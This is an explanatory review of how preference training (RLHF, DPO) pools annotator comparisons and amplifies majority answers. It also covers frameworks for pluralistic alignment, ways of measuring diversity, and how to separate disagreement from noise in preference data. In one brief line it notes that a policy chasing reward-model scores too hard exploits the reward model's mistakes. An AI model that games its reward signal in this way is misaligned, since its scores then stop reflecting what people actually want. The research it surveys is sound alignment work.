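# Reward-model ensembles and multi-peaked objectives as safeguards for minority preferences in language-model training

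## How preference training comes to favour the majority's answer

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it again to give the kind of answer people want. Much of this second round relies on annotators who read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works well when people broadly agree on what makes a good answer. When they disagree, training still has to combine their conflicting choices into one model, which tends to give the most popular answer far more often than its popularity would warrant.

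Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people would raise the minimum wage, 20% would expand education and job training, 15% would introduce a universal basic income and 10% would lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that reflected these views would recommend a higher minimum wage in 55% of its answers. They argue that standard preference training instead pushes a model towards recommending it almost every time.

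Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. One is to replace the single program that scores responses with an ensemble of several, to preserve differences between annotators. The other is to change the training objective so that the finished model keeps several favoured answers, giving it a multimodal, or multi-peaked, distribution. Whether either remedy helps depends on where the minority's preferences disappear. They disappear first when developers pool everybody's comparisons into one set of scores, and again when they train the language model to earn high scores. Correcting one step would not prevent the loss at the other.

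### From comparisons to a trained model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the standard procedure into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good example answers. The resulting model is called the *reference policy*. "Policy" here means the language model treated as a probability distribution, which gives every possible response to a prompt some probability.

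Next come the comparisons. The reference policy produces pairs of responses (to "Please suggest a drink", say, one that recommends coffee and one that recommends tea) and annotators choose between them. The fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other is its *vote share*. Annotators can only ever see a tiny sample of the responses a model might give, so developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any response to any prompt a numerical score, r. To connect scores with choices they assume the *Bradley-Terry model*:

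$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if four people in five prefer coffee to tea, the odds are 4 to 1 and coffee should score log 4, or about 1.39, higher than tea. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

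In the last step developers train the policy to earn high scores, though not without restraint. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy that chases its scores too hard will end up exploiting its mistakes. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

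The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero if the policy has not moved from the reference, and it grows as the policy shifts more probability. The weight beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. Some writers define beta inversely, but here a small beta means a weak penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the ideal solution is the same.

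### Pooling: one score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single scale of quality with some noise around it, so it can represent inconsistent choices but not lasting differences between people. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a single truth. If half the annotators want bluntness and half want tact, the fitted model still gives each response only one score.

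In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the score used in an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives.

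At the best fit, no small change in any one score can improve the match with the data. This implies that, for each response, the average predicted win rate across all opponents equals the average actual win rate, which is the Borda count. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of responses, and scores that can take any value. Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption slightly, allowing some responses to appear more often than others as long as each average uses the same frequencies. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the same result for leaderboards of competing models, but warns that it may fail when the number of comparisons varies from pair to pair. Real preference data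 are far from meeting these assumptions, so the theorem is best read as describing what the method tends towards.

As a result, training does not account for how strongly people hold a preference. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant to help high-school students with college admissions and asks its users which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from well-off families and prefer other information, so the reward model gives these responses lower scores and the assistant learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students lose information that might have helped them see how to afford college.

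Suppose that 80% of the users are well off and that each of them loses one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while each of the others gains fifty. Mentioning it then brings an average gain of more than nine units per user, yet it loses the comparison 80 to 20, and would lose by the same margin if the gain were five hundred. A better formula than Bradley-Terry would not remove the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method working from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit, however much data it has. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if personal differences scatter people's valuations in the same way for every response, so the responses put at a disadvantage are those that divide people more than others do.

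An experiment of theirs with made-up data shows how sharply. They placed options on a line from 0 to 1 and let each option's value equal its position up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8 an option was worth either twice its position or nothing, depending on which of two equally large groups the annotator belonged to. Average value therefore keeps rising all the way to 1. The Borda count climbs to about 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to around a half, and the scores of an ordinary reward model followed the Borda count closely. (In response to results like this, the same researchers proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores.)

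Pooling is not the same as majority rule. For example, 51% of annotators might rank three responses A, B, C, while the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 2 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 1 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | 0 |

A is the favourite of 51% of people, but B has the higher Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these percentages puts B about 0.71 above A, which predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally favours broadly acceptable responses, rewarding the compromise that no group strongly objects to. The standard complaint is that it also favours bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike.

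Whether B deserves its win depends on what C is. If C is a distinct answer, B is the better compromise. But C might just be a clumsier wording of B, which would explain the rankings in the example. Without C, A wins 51 to 49. A language model can easily produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores can then reflect how many versions of an answer were in the sample, regardless of how many people wanted it. A minority view that the reference policy seldom expresses has few paraphrases in the sample to raise its score.

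Developers can also change the rule before fitting the reward model, by having several annotators judge each pair and keeping only the majority's verdict. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the reward model then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A now comes first with two wins, and in general any response that beats every other by majority always comes first. The paper recommends the change for that reason, and the change works as a way of respecting majorities.

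Reducing each comparison to its winner before training is a step backwards for minorities, because the reward model can no longer distinguish a 51/49 split from a 99/1 split. With just two responses and a unanimous label, the best fit pushes their scores apart without limit unless developers stop training early or add a penalty on large scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority vote first.

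Xiao, Shi and colleagues describe a different practice, in which cost limits developers to one annotator per pair. Every recorded share is then 0% or 100%, and the reward model again ranks first a response that beats all the others in the recorded labels. If the single annotator who judged A against B came from the 49%, B is recorded as the winner even though the majority prefers A. Reward models generalise across prompts, so many single verdicts on similar questions probably add up to something closer to a vote share. The theorem does not settle whether they do, because it takes the comparisons among one set of responses as given.

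### Amplification: the odds to the power of 1/β

Now suppose pooling had done no harm: there are two responses, and the gap between their scores matches the annotators' split exactly. The policy that training aims at still does not reproduce the split. To see why, rewrite the objective. Since r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, the score and the penalty fit under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

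Dividing π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β} by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution. Call it π*. The right-hand side then becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

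or, in words, the reference probability times an exponential of the score, with the score first divided by beta. For two responses Z cancels from the ratio. And because the Bradley-Terry model makes e^{r(y₁)−r(y₂)} equal to the vote odds p/(1−p), where p is the vote share of y₁,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

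Training raises the annotators' odds to the power of 1/β. Slocum and colleagues state the result in this form and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the power between 10 and 100. The table shows the probability of the more popular response when the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
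| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When four people in five are on one side, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The top row deserves more attention than the bottom one, because many people would accept a model that leans heavily towards an 80% majority, but it is harder to defend one that gives 98% of its answers to a side with 51% of the votes. These figures assume that the scores stay in the units of the Bradley-Terry fit. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten, so a published beta is little guide to the exponent unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

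Xiao, Li and colleagues named the extreme outcome *preference collapse*, in which the policy gives the favoured response so much more probability than its vote share that minority preferences nearly vanish. They stress that this can happen even with a flawless reward model, which makes their diagnosis different from the complaint that one reward model cannot represent a varied population. Both problems can occur together. In the college-aid example, pooling puts the Pell Grant on the losing side of an 80/20 split, and a beta of 0.1 then amplifies the majority's lead, cutting the Pell Grant's share of responses from one in five to about one in a million. In the three-response example, the same beta gives B about 99.9% of the probability, and the response that 51% of annotators rank first appears less than once in a thousand times.

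Real reference policies are uneven, unlike the one assumed so far. When Xiao, Li and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy very often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response. They suspect this is due to differences in length, because a longer response's probability is the product of more numbers below one. The reward model's splits on the same pairs were much more moderate. The reference policy's imbalance carries over to the ideal policy. If the reference policy favours the other response 99 to 1 over one that 80% of annotators prefer, the popular response gets only about 4% of the probability, even at a beta of 1, where the exponent does not distort the annotators' preferences.

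A smaller beta reduces the reference policy's influence and amplifies the majority's margin, so the probability of the same response rises to 99.99% at a beta of 0.1. When the vote is close, the reference policy can still determine which response becomes more likely. At that beta, a 60/40 tilt in the reference towards the less popular response is enough to cancel a 51/49 vote. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two responses earn exactly the same score, their relative probability stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the beta. The "favoured" response in preference collapse is therefore sometimes the one the model was already likely to give, rather than the one most annotators favour.

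Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) credits the penalty with preserving diversity, and finds that without it diversity declines for as long as training continues. Both claims are consistent with the formula. With no penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, even on a 51/49 vote, so some penalty is much better than none. Slocum and colleagues object that a single weight controls both how closely the policy stays to the reference and how widely it spreads its answers, so developers who lower it to let the policy learn also lose the spread. Some newer objectives control the two separately. Without that separation, a better optimiser will not help because, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, collapse is the correct solution to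 the stated problem.

### What training actually reaches

The formula gives the optimal policy, which a real training run may never reach. Developers often stop training early, so the policy ends up somewhere between the reference and the optimum and is less collapsed than the table suggests. Xiao, Li and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but do not consider it a solution, because the optimum is unchanged.

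Training can also produce a policy more concentrated than the ideal one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where a response is simply valid or invalid. For a very small beta, the ideal policy keeps all the valid responses in their original proportions, but a network of limited flexibility may be unable to represent that policy. Because the penalty for departing from the original model is weak, any gain in validity outweighs closeness to that model, and training tends to settle for a policy that repeats a few safe answers. The same could plausibly happen with human preferences, though the paper's argument covers only binary rewards. The effect in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than the numbers in the table suggest, and it has to be measured.

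In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how far the responses differed in meaning. The effective number of distinct responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. Variety of wording held steady or rose, so the finished models' responses meant much the same thing in different words.

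Most of that loss came before preference training. In the line of models built for step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning and DPO removed only a further 4 points. In the line built for general instructions, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO a further 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the reasoning models had learned from the outputs of only two other models and had little diversity left for DPO to remove. These results do not test the amplification formula, which predicts the relative probability of two responses, not the average distance between texts. They do show that the reference policy may already be narrow when preference training begins, and under the formula that narrowness carries over to the trained model.

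Preference training alone can still do considerable harm. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. A score for diversity of meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, but fell to 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm of the classic pipeline. When the model first had supervised fine-tuning on news articles, the score was already 0.30 before preference training, and neither method changed it by more than 0.01.

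None of these measures shows whether a model's answers match the spread of opinion among people. Two other studies come closer, but both tested finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put 20 opinion-survey questions to a model under five personas each, repeating each combination 50 times. In 80 of the 100 combinations, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses, and in 57 the answer never varied. Some of this concentration may be right, because a persona is narrower than a population, but hardly all of it. *SimBench* (2025) compared many models' answers with human survey responses. Base models came closest to the human distribution on questions where people were divided, and instruction-tuned models on questions where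 people mostly agreed.

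## What it means to preserve minority views

If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and a model gives it 98% of the time, the other 49% are underrepresented, but it is not obvious what the model should do instead. It could give each answer about half the time, present both answers every time, or find out which one the user would prefer. Researchers use words like "diversity" and "pluralism" for all three approaches, even though they would produce very different models.

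### Five aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three kinds of pluralism that most later work has adopted. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question, usually within a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully represent a viewpoint on request.

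Papers often confuse these aims with two others. The first is variety of wording, which matters for fiction or brainstorming but does not affect whose opinions appear. The second is a guaranteed level of satisfaction for whichever group the model serves worst, which is the purpose of the max-min objective. A model could achieve this without ever voicing that group's opinions.

Usage has become more careful since 2024, but it is not uniform. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues that a claim of pluralism means little until it specifies whose views the model should represent. The paper identifies 29 papers that specified both an aim and a group of people. These included 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only 4 of Overton pluralism, with a paper counted more than once if it tested several combinations of aim and group.

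Papers still use these terms differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting what one user wants does not show how a population disagrees. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* uses "distributional pluralism" to mean how much of the range of human responses a model covers, which is closer to Overton pluralism than to matching how often people give each response.

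### Two things that can have several peaks

"Multi-peaked" can describe either the policy's distribution over responses or the population's distribution of scores for one response. In the college-aid example, users' scores for a response that mentions the Pell Grant have two peaks, one for the well-off majority and one for low-income students, regardless of the policy's distribution. When users ask for a cat's name, nearly everyone might be equally content with any of twenty names. Each name's scores would then have one peak, but a good policy's distribution would have twenty, one for each name.

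Preserving disagreement in the reward models does not ensure that the trained policy will preserve it. A response that everybody scores 5 has the same average as one that half the population scores 0 and the other half 10. An ensemble of reward models can record the difference, particularly if it has pairwise calibration, meaning that the share of reward models favouring a response matches the share of annotators who do. But if developers average the ensemble's scores and train the policy on the result, the policy will still concentrate on the response with the highest average.

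The number of peaks in a policy also depends on what counts as the same answer. A policy might make a hundred phrasings of one recommendation likely, but they would all express the same opinion. Overton pluralism does not require a multi-peaked policy, since a model could give the same overview of all the opinions every time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model towards such answers. Objectives that keep several favoured answers are therefore most directly relevant to distributional pluralism.

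### The aims applied to four cases

In an imaginary survey on income inequality, 55% of respondents favored a higher minimum wage, 10% favored tax cuts for the wealthy, and two other proposals drew 20% and 15%. A model that always argues for a higher minimum wage but rewords the argument each time varies only its wording. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all four proposals, and a distributionally pluralistic model recommends each one as often as respondents chose it. A steerable model argues for tax cuts when a user asks for that view.

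The proportional model gives every view some of the time, but the view a user hears does not depend on who is asking. A supporter of tax cuts therefore hears their own view one time in ten. Across all users, the chance of hearing one's own view is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 37.5%, whereas a model that always recommends the minimum wage gives 55% of users their own view.

To apply the fifth aim, we also need to know how much people dislike answers that favour somebody else. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues, with approval converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Approval of responses written from one side's perspective averaged about 0.75 among people on that side and just under 0.5 among their opponents. Responses with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among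 conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. The table applies these averages to a hypothetical issue on which 80% of people take the liberal side.

| The model's answers | Majority's approval | Minority's approval | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's side | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.694 |
| One side at random, 80/20 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.662 |
| Both sides every time | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.688 |

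Proportional answers have the lowest average approval and do little for the minority. Always taking the majority's side has the highest average by a small margin, but balanced answers, which give both sides, are far better for the worse-served group. On these figures, a side would prefer proportional answers to balanced ones only if it made up more than about 78% of the population. Some issues are harder than the average, however. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when a balanced response replaced one that agreed with them. Stray and colleagues attribute this drop to disapproval of including the other side at all.

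If 80% of people know the answer to a factual question, a model that always gives the majority's answer is always right, and a proportional one is wrong one time in five. Always giving the majority's answer would be preference collapse on a question of values, but it is the desired result here. Sorensen and colleagues exclude such questions from the Overton window and warn that a badly chosen window leads to false balance. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority agrees with it, though the second test would count a widespread misconception as correct. Guaranteeing a level of approval is also risky, because the people who are mistaken may be the least satisfied with the truth.

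Uncertain facts call for the same treatment. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Always predicting heads is right 80% of the time, but predicting heads 80% of the time and tails 20% of the time is right only 68% of the time.

Most people consider some minority views harmful. Suppose 10% of people think employers should be free to turn away applicants of a certain religion. A proportional model would advocate this in a tenth of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but somebody then has to decide which answers are reasonable.

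Stray and colleagues propose that if an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is entitled to representation. With room for four positions, the threshold is 25%, so in the inequality survey only supporters of the minimum wage would be guaranteed a place. Supporters of tax cuts would be guaranteed one only if the answer had room for ten. The rule would also admit a harmful view with enough supporters. Stray and colleagues largely accept this, arguing that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy, but they make an exception for incitement to violence.

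Steering requires a similar decision about which viewpoints a user may request. *POW* (2025) tested which views existing models would express when instructed to take extreme positions. The max-min objective depends on which groups the developers include. If they include people who hold a hostile view but not the people it targets, training may move the model towards hostility to satisfy the worst-off group. Including both groups could reverse that.

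Suppose the inequality survey included a fifth proposal, a modest rise in the minimum wage with some extra training, and everybody ranked it second. If people were evenly split on how to order the rest, this compromise would have a Borda count of 75%, against about 66% for the higher minimum wage. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons would rank it first, although nobody did. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the ideal policy would recommend it about 97% of the time.

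A model that matches people's first choices would never recommend a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Yet that compromise could easily be the best answer for the worst-served group, and people do sometimes want such answers. Sorensen and colleagues cite a DeepMind project that trained a model to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to statements written by individuals. Whether ordinary preference training has failed when it passes over a compromise depends on what the training was meant to achieve.

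### Should answers be proportional?

Proportional answers are useful when the task is to describe a population, because a model that always gave the majority's view would describe it inaccurately. Sorensen and colleagues mention piloting surveys and simulating social systems as examples. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that work on public policy, public communication and health guidance often needs the spread of opinion rather than one representative answer.

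The argument for proportionality in ordinary conversation is that a single model can give millions of people the same opinion, whereas someone who consults several human advisers may hear several. Proportional sampling would keep the overall mix of advice roughly as diverse as the population's views.

That diversity is visible only to somebody who compares many conversations. Each user still gets one recommendation, with no sign that another user was told something else, and so misses the chance to weigh the alternatives. It would be better for the model to state the split. Wagner and Abend recommend that models report the probabilities of events explicitly in their answers, instead of leaving users to infer them from how often the model says each thing. A model can do the same with opinions, for example by saying that 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and 10% favour tax cuts, and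 explaining why.

Proportionality also requires a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions should set the target for a model used worldwide, and point out that no data exist on people's answers to many open-ended questions. Randomness is also unwelcome in settings such as customer support, where the operator needs consistent behaviour.

Stray and colleagues defend a form of neutrality instead. They first rule out any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They then choose the remaining response that the two sides approve of most equally. They argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that a shared source is better than a separate one for each faction. The preference for a shared source is also a reason not to rely on steering, which could give every user their own side's case. Equal approval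 gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, although they allow that approval in proportion to each side's size may suit some cases.

One objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval usually helps minorities, because they often have less power, and that people disagree about which side is more powerful. Balancing two sides can also leave out everyone else. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found six distinct viewpoints on a question about gun control, and warn that a neutral answer may omit or misrepresent minorities. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites their work as showing a moderate negative correlation between the range of viewpoints a model covers and its political neutrality.

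Refusing to answer also treats both sides alike, and it spares developers from choosing which views to include. It is most defensible when every available answer would promote something harmful. On an ordinary policy question, it leaves both sides without an answer, and it would fail Stray and colleagues' rule whenever another answer pleased both sides more. They add that a model designed to influence nobody would have to withhold the facts most likely to change people's minds.

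Proportional answers are well justified when a model describes opinion but poorly justified when it advises individuals. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish estimating what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A survey tool should reproduce the share of people who hold each view, but a tool for public deliberation might reasonably give neglected arguments more space than their popularity warrants.

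### What each measure leaves out

Whether a remedy appears to work can depend on the measure used. The next table compares four models on the original inequality question. The effective number of opinions is the exponential of the *entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread. The distance from the survey is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares.

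| The model's answers | Effective number of opinions | Distance from survey | Opinions in each answer | Chance that one answer includes tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, reworded each time | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0% |
| One proposal, in proportion | 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| One proposal, each equally often | 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 25% |
| All four proposals every time | 1 | – | 4 | 100% |

Moving from proportional to equal shares raises the entropy but worsens the match with the survey. The last model has the lowest possible entropy, yet it is the only one that shows every user the minority's view. If researchers counted distinct texts instead of distinct opinions, the first model could score as the most diverse. Even when they count opinions, a high score may come from positions that nobody holds.

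Measuring distance from survey shares avoids that mistake, but the distance can be small even when a model makes a serious omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. In another of their examples, one group favours an option by 80% to 20% and an equally large group opposes it by the same margin. A model that attributes each group's opinions to the other matches the overall population perfectly but is wrong by 0.6 for both groups.

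Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure Overton pluralism as the share of viewpoints that a model's responses cover. They asked 1,209 Americans to write their views, vote on one another's statements and rate how well responses from eight models represented their views. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave a response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, and only 69% of viewpoints were covered by at least one model.

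Coverage can count every viewpoint equally or weight each by its number of supporters. On the gun-control question, a response that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who held a mixed position would cover two of the six viewpoints, scoring 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The weighted score is more practical when there are many rare opinions, but it hides the loss of minority views. Neither score penalises a model for adding views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring the fraction of views in a response that have real supporters.

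Steering a model towards a group's viewpoint should be tested against the group's actual answers. Wu and Bodhwani measure the distance between the model's answers and the group's before and after steering, then subtract the second distance from the first. The result is positive only if steering brings the model closer to the group. A large change in the model's answers does not show this, because the model may have moved towards a stereotype.

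The welfare of the worst-served group calls for a reward or win rate calculated separately for each group. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that connects this measure to the ordinary average. If u₁ to uₙ are the satisfaction scores of n people, then

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 this is the average, at α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. Using the approval figures for the 80/20 issue, at α = 0 always taking the majority's side scores 0.694 and giving both sides scores 0.688. At α = 1 the scores are 0.683 and 0.688, and in the limit they are 0.47 and 0.68. A paper that reports only average reward could therefore present a change that hurts the minority as an improvement.

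Using group scores requires assuming that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's, and a group's average can hide unhappy members. Dividing people into smaller groups reveals more of those differences but leaves fewer people in each. If 10 out of 50 respondents in a group choose an answer, sampling error alone gives that 20% a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, so an apparent minority view may be partly noise.

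## Telling disagreement from error in preference data

If three annotators prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other, the fourth may value different qualities in an answer, may have missed a factual mistake, or may have read the question differently. The recorded vote is 3 to 1 in every case, and any method that tries to preserve minority preferences has to start from that vote.

### Three kinds of split vote

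In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. They treat disagreement as signal when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement over an ambiguous prompt falls between the two. For example, a public dataset pairs the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" with one response that describes such a server and another that starts acting like one. Annotators who choose differently here may have the same tastes but disagree about what the user meant.

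These causes also overlap. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that an ambiguous text can lead people from different backgrounds to systematically different readings. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) also uses annotators' own confidence as evidence, since low confidence may point to a borderline example or unclear instructions.

Model uncertainty concerns the reward model, not the annotators. If a thousand people split evenly over two responses, a reward model can estimate that split with little uncertainty. Its score for a response in a language that is rare in its training data may be very uncertain, even if everybody would agree about the response. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model attributes all the randomness to the annotators' choices, so the only uncertainty left in the scores comes from limited data.

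| Source | If more people vote | If the same person votes again | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The split settles at its true value | Usually the same choice | Preserve it |
| Random mistakes | The split settles at a distorted value | Often a different choice | Correct for it |
| Ambiguous prompt | The split settles at the share of each reading | The same choice, if the reading is the same | Ask the user, or cover both readings |
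| Model uncertainty | It shrinks | It may shrink a little | Collect more data |

Later methods depend on this distinction because a method that preserves the split preserves the mistakes in it. If a share p of people truly prefer a response and each annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, the observed share is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Suppose everybody prefers coffee to tea but chooses tea by mistake 10% of the time. The vote comes out at 90/10, as it would if one person in ten preferred tea and nobody made mistakes. An ensemble with perfect pairwise calibration would then give a tenth of its weight to reward models that represent nobody's preferences. If 80% truly prefer coffee, the same error rate turns 80/20 into 74/26. Random mistakes pull the split towards even, so they make minorities look larger than they are.

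### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They set aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified the disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

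| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

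The classification is a matter of judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement). "Errors" here means that a response contained a mistake, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. It does not include careless clicks, so the table cannot show how much of a split is noise from careless clicking.

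Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, and the table supports them. It also shows that much of this preference concerns length and layout, so a method that faithfully preserved these splits would mostly preserve a taste for short answers or bullet points. That is useful, but it is not the same as protecting a minority's values. The refusal and safety rows come closer to disagreement about values, but they are almost empty in HelpSteer2, so the choice of prompts determines which minorities a dataset can reveal.

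A reward model trained on every vote may still not learn where people disagree. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, once with the majority's verdict and once with all the individual labels, and checked whether a small gap between the two responses' scores identified the disputed pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and using the individual labels made almost no difference. A small gap is also hard to interpret, since it can mean either that people are divided or that they are indifferent.

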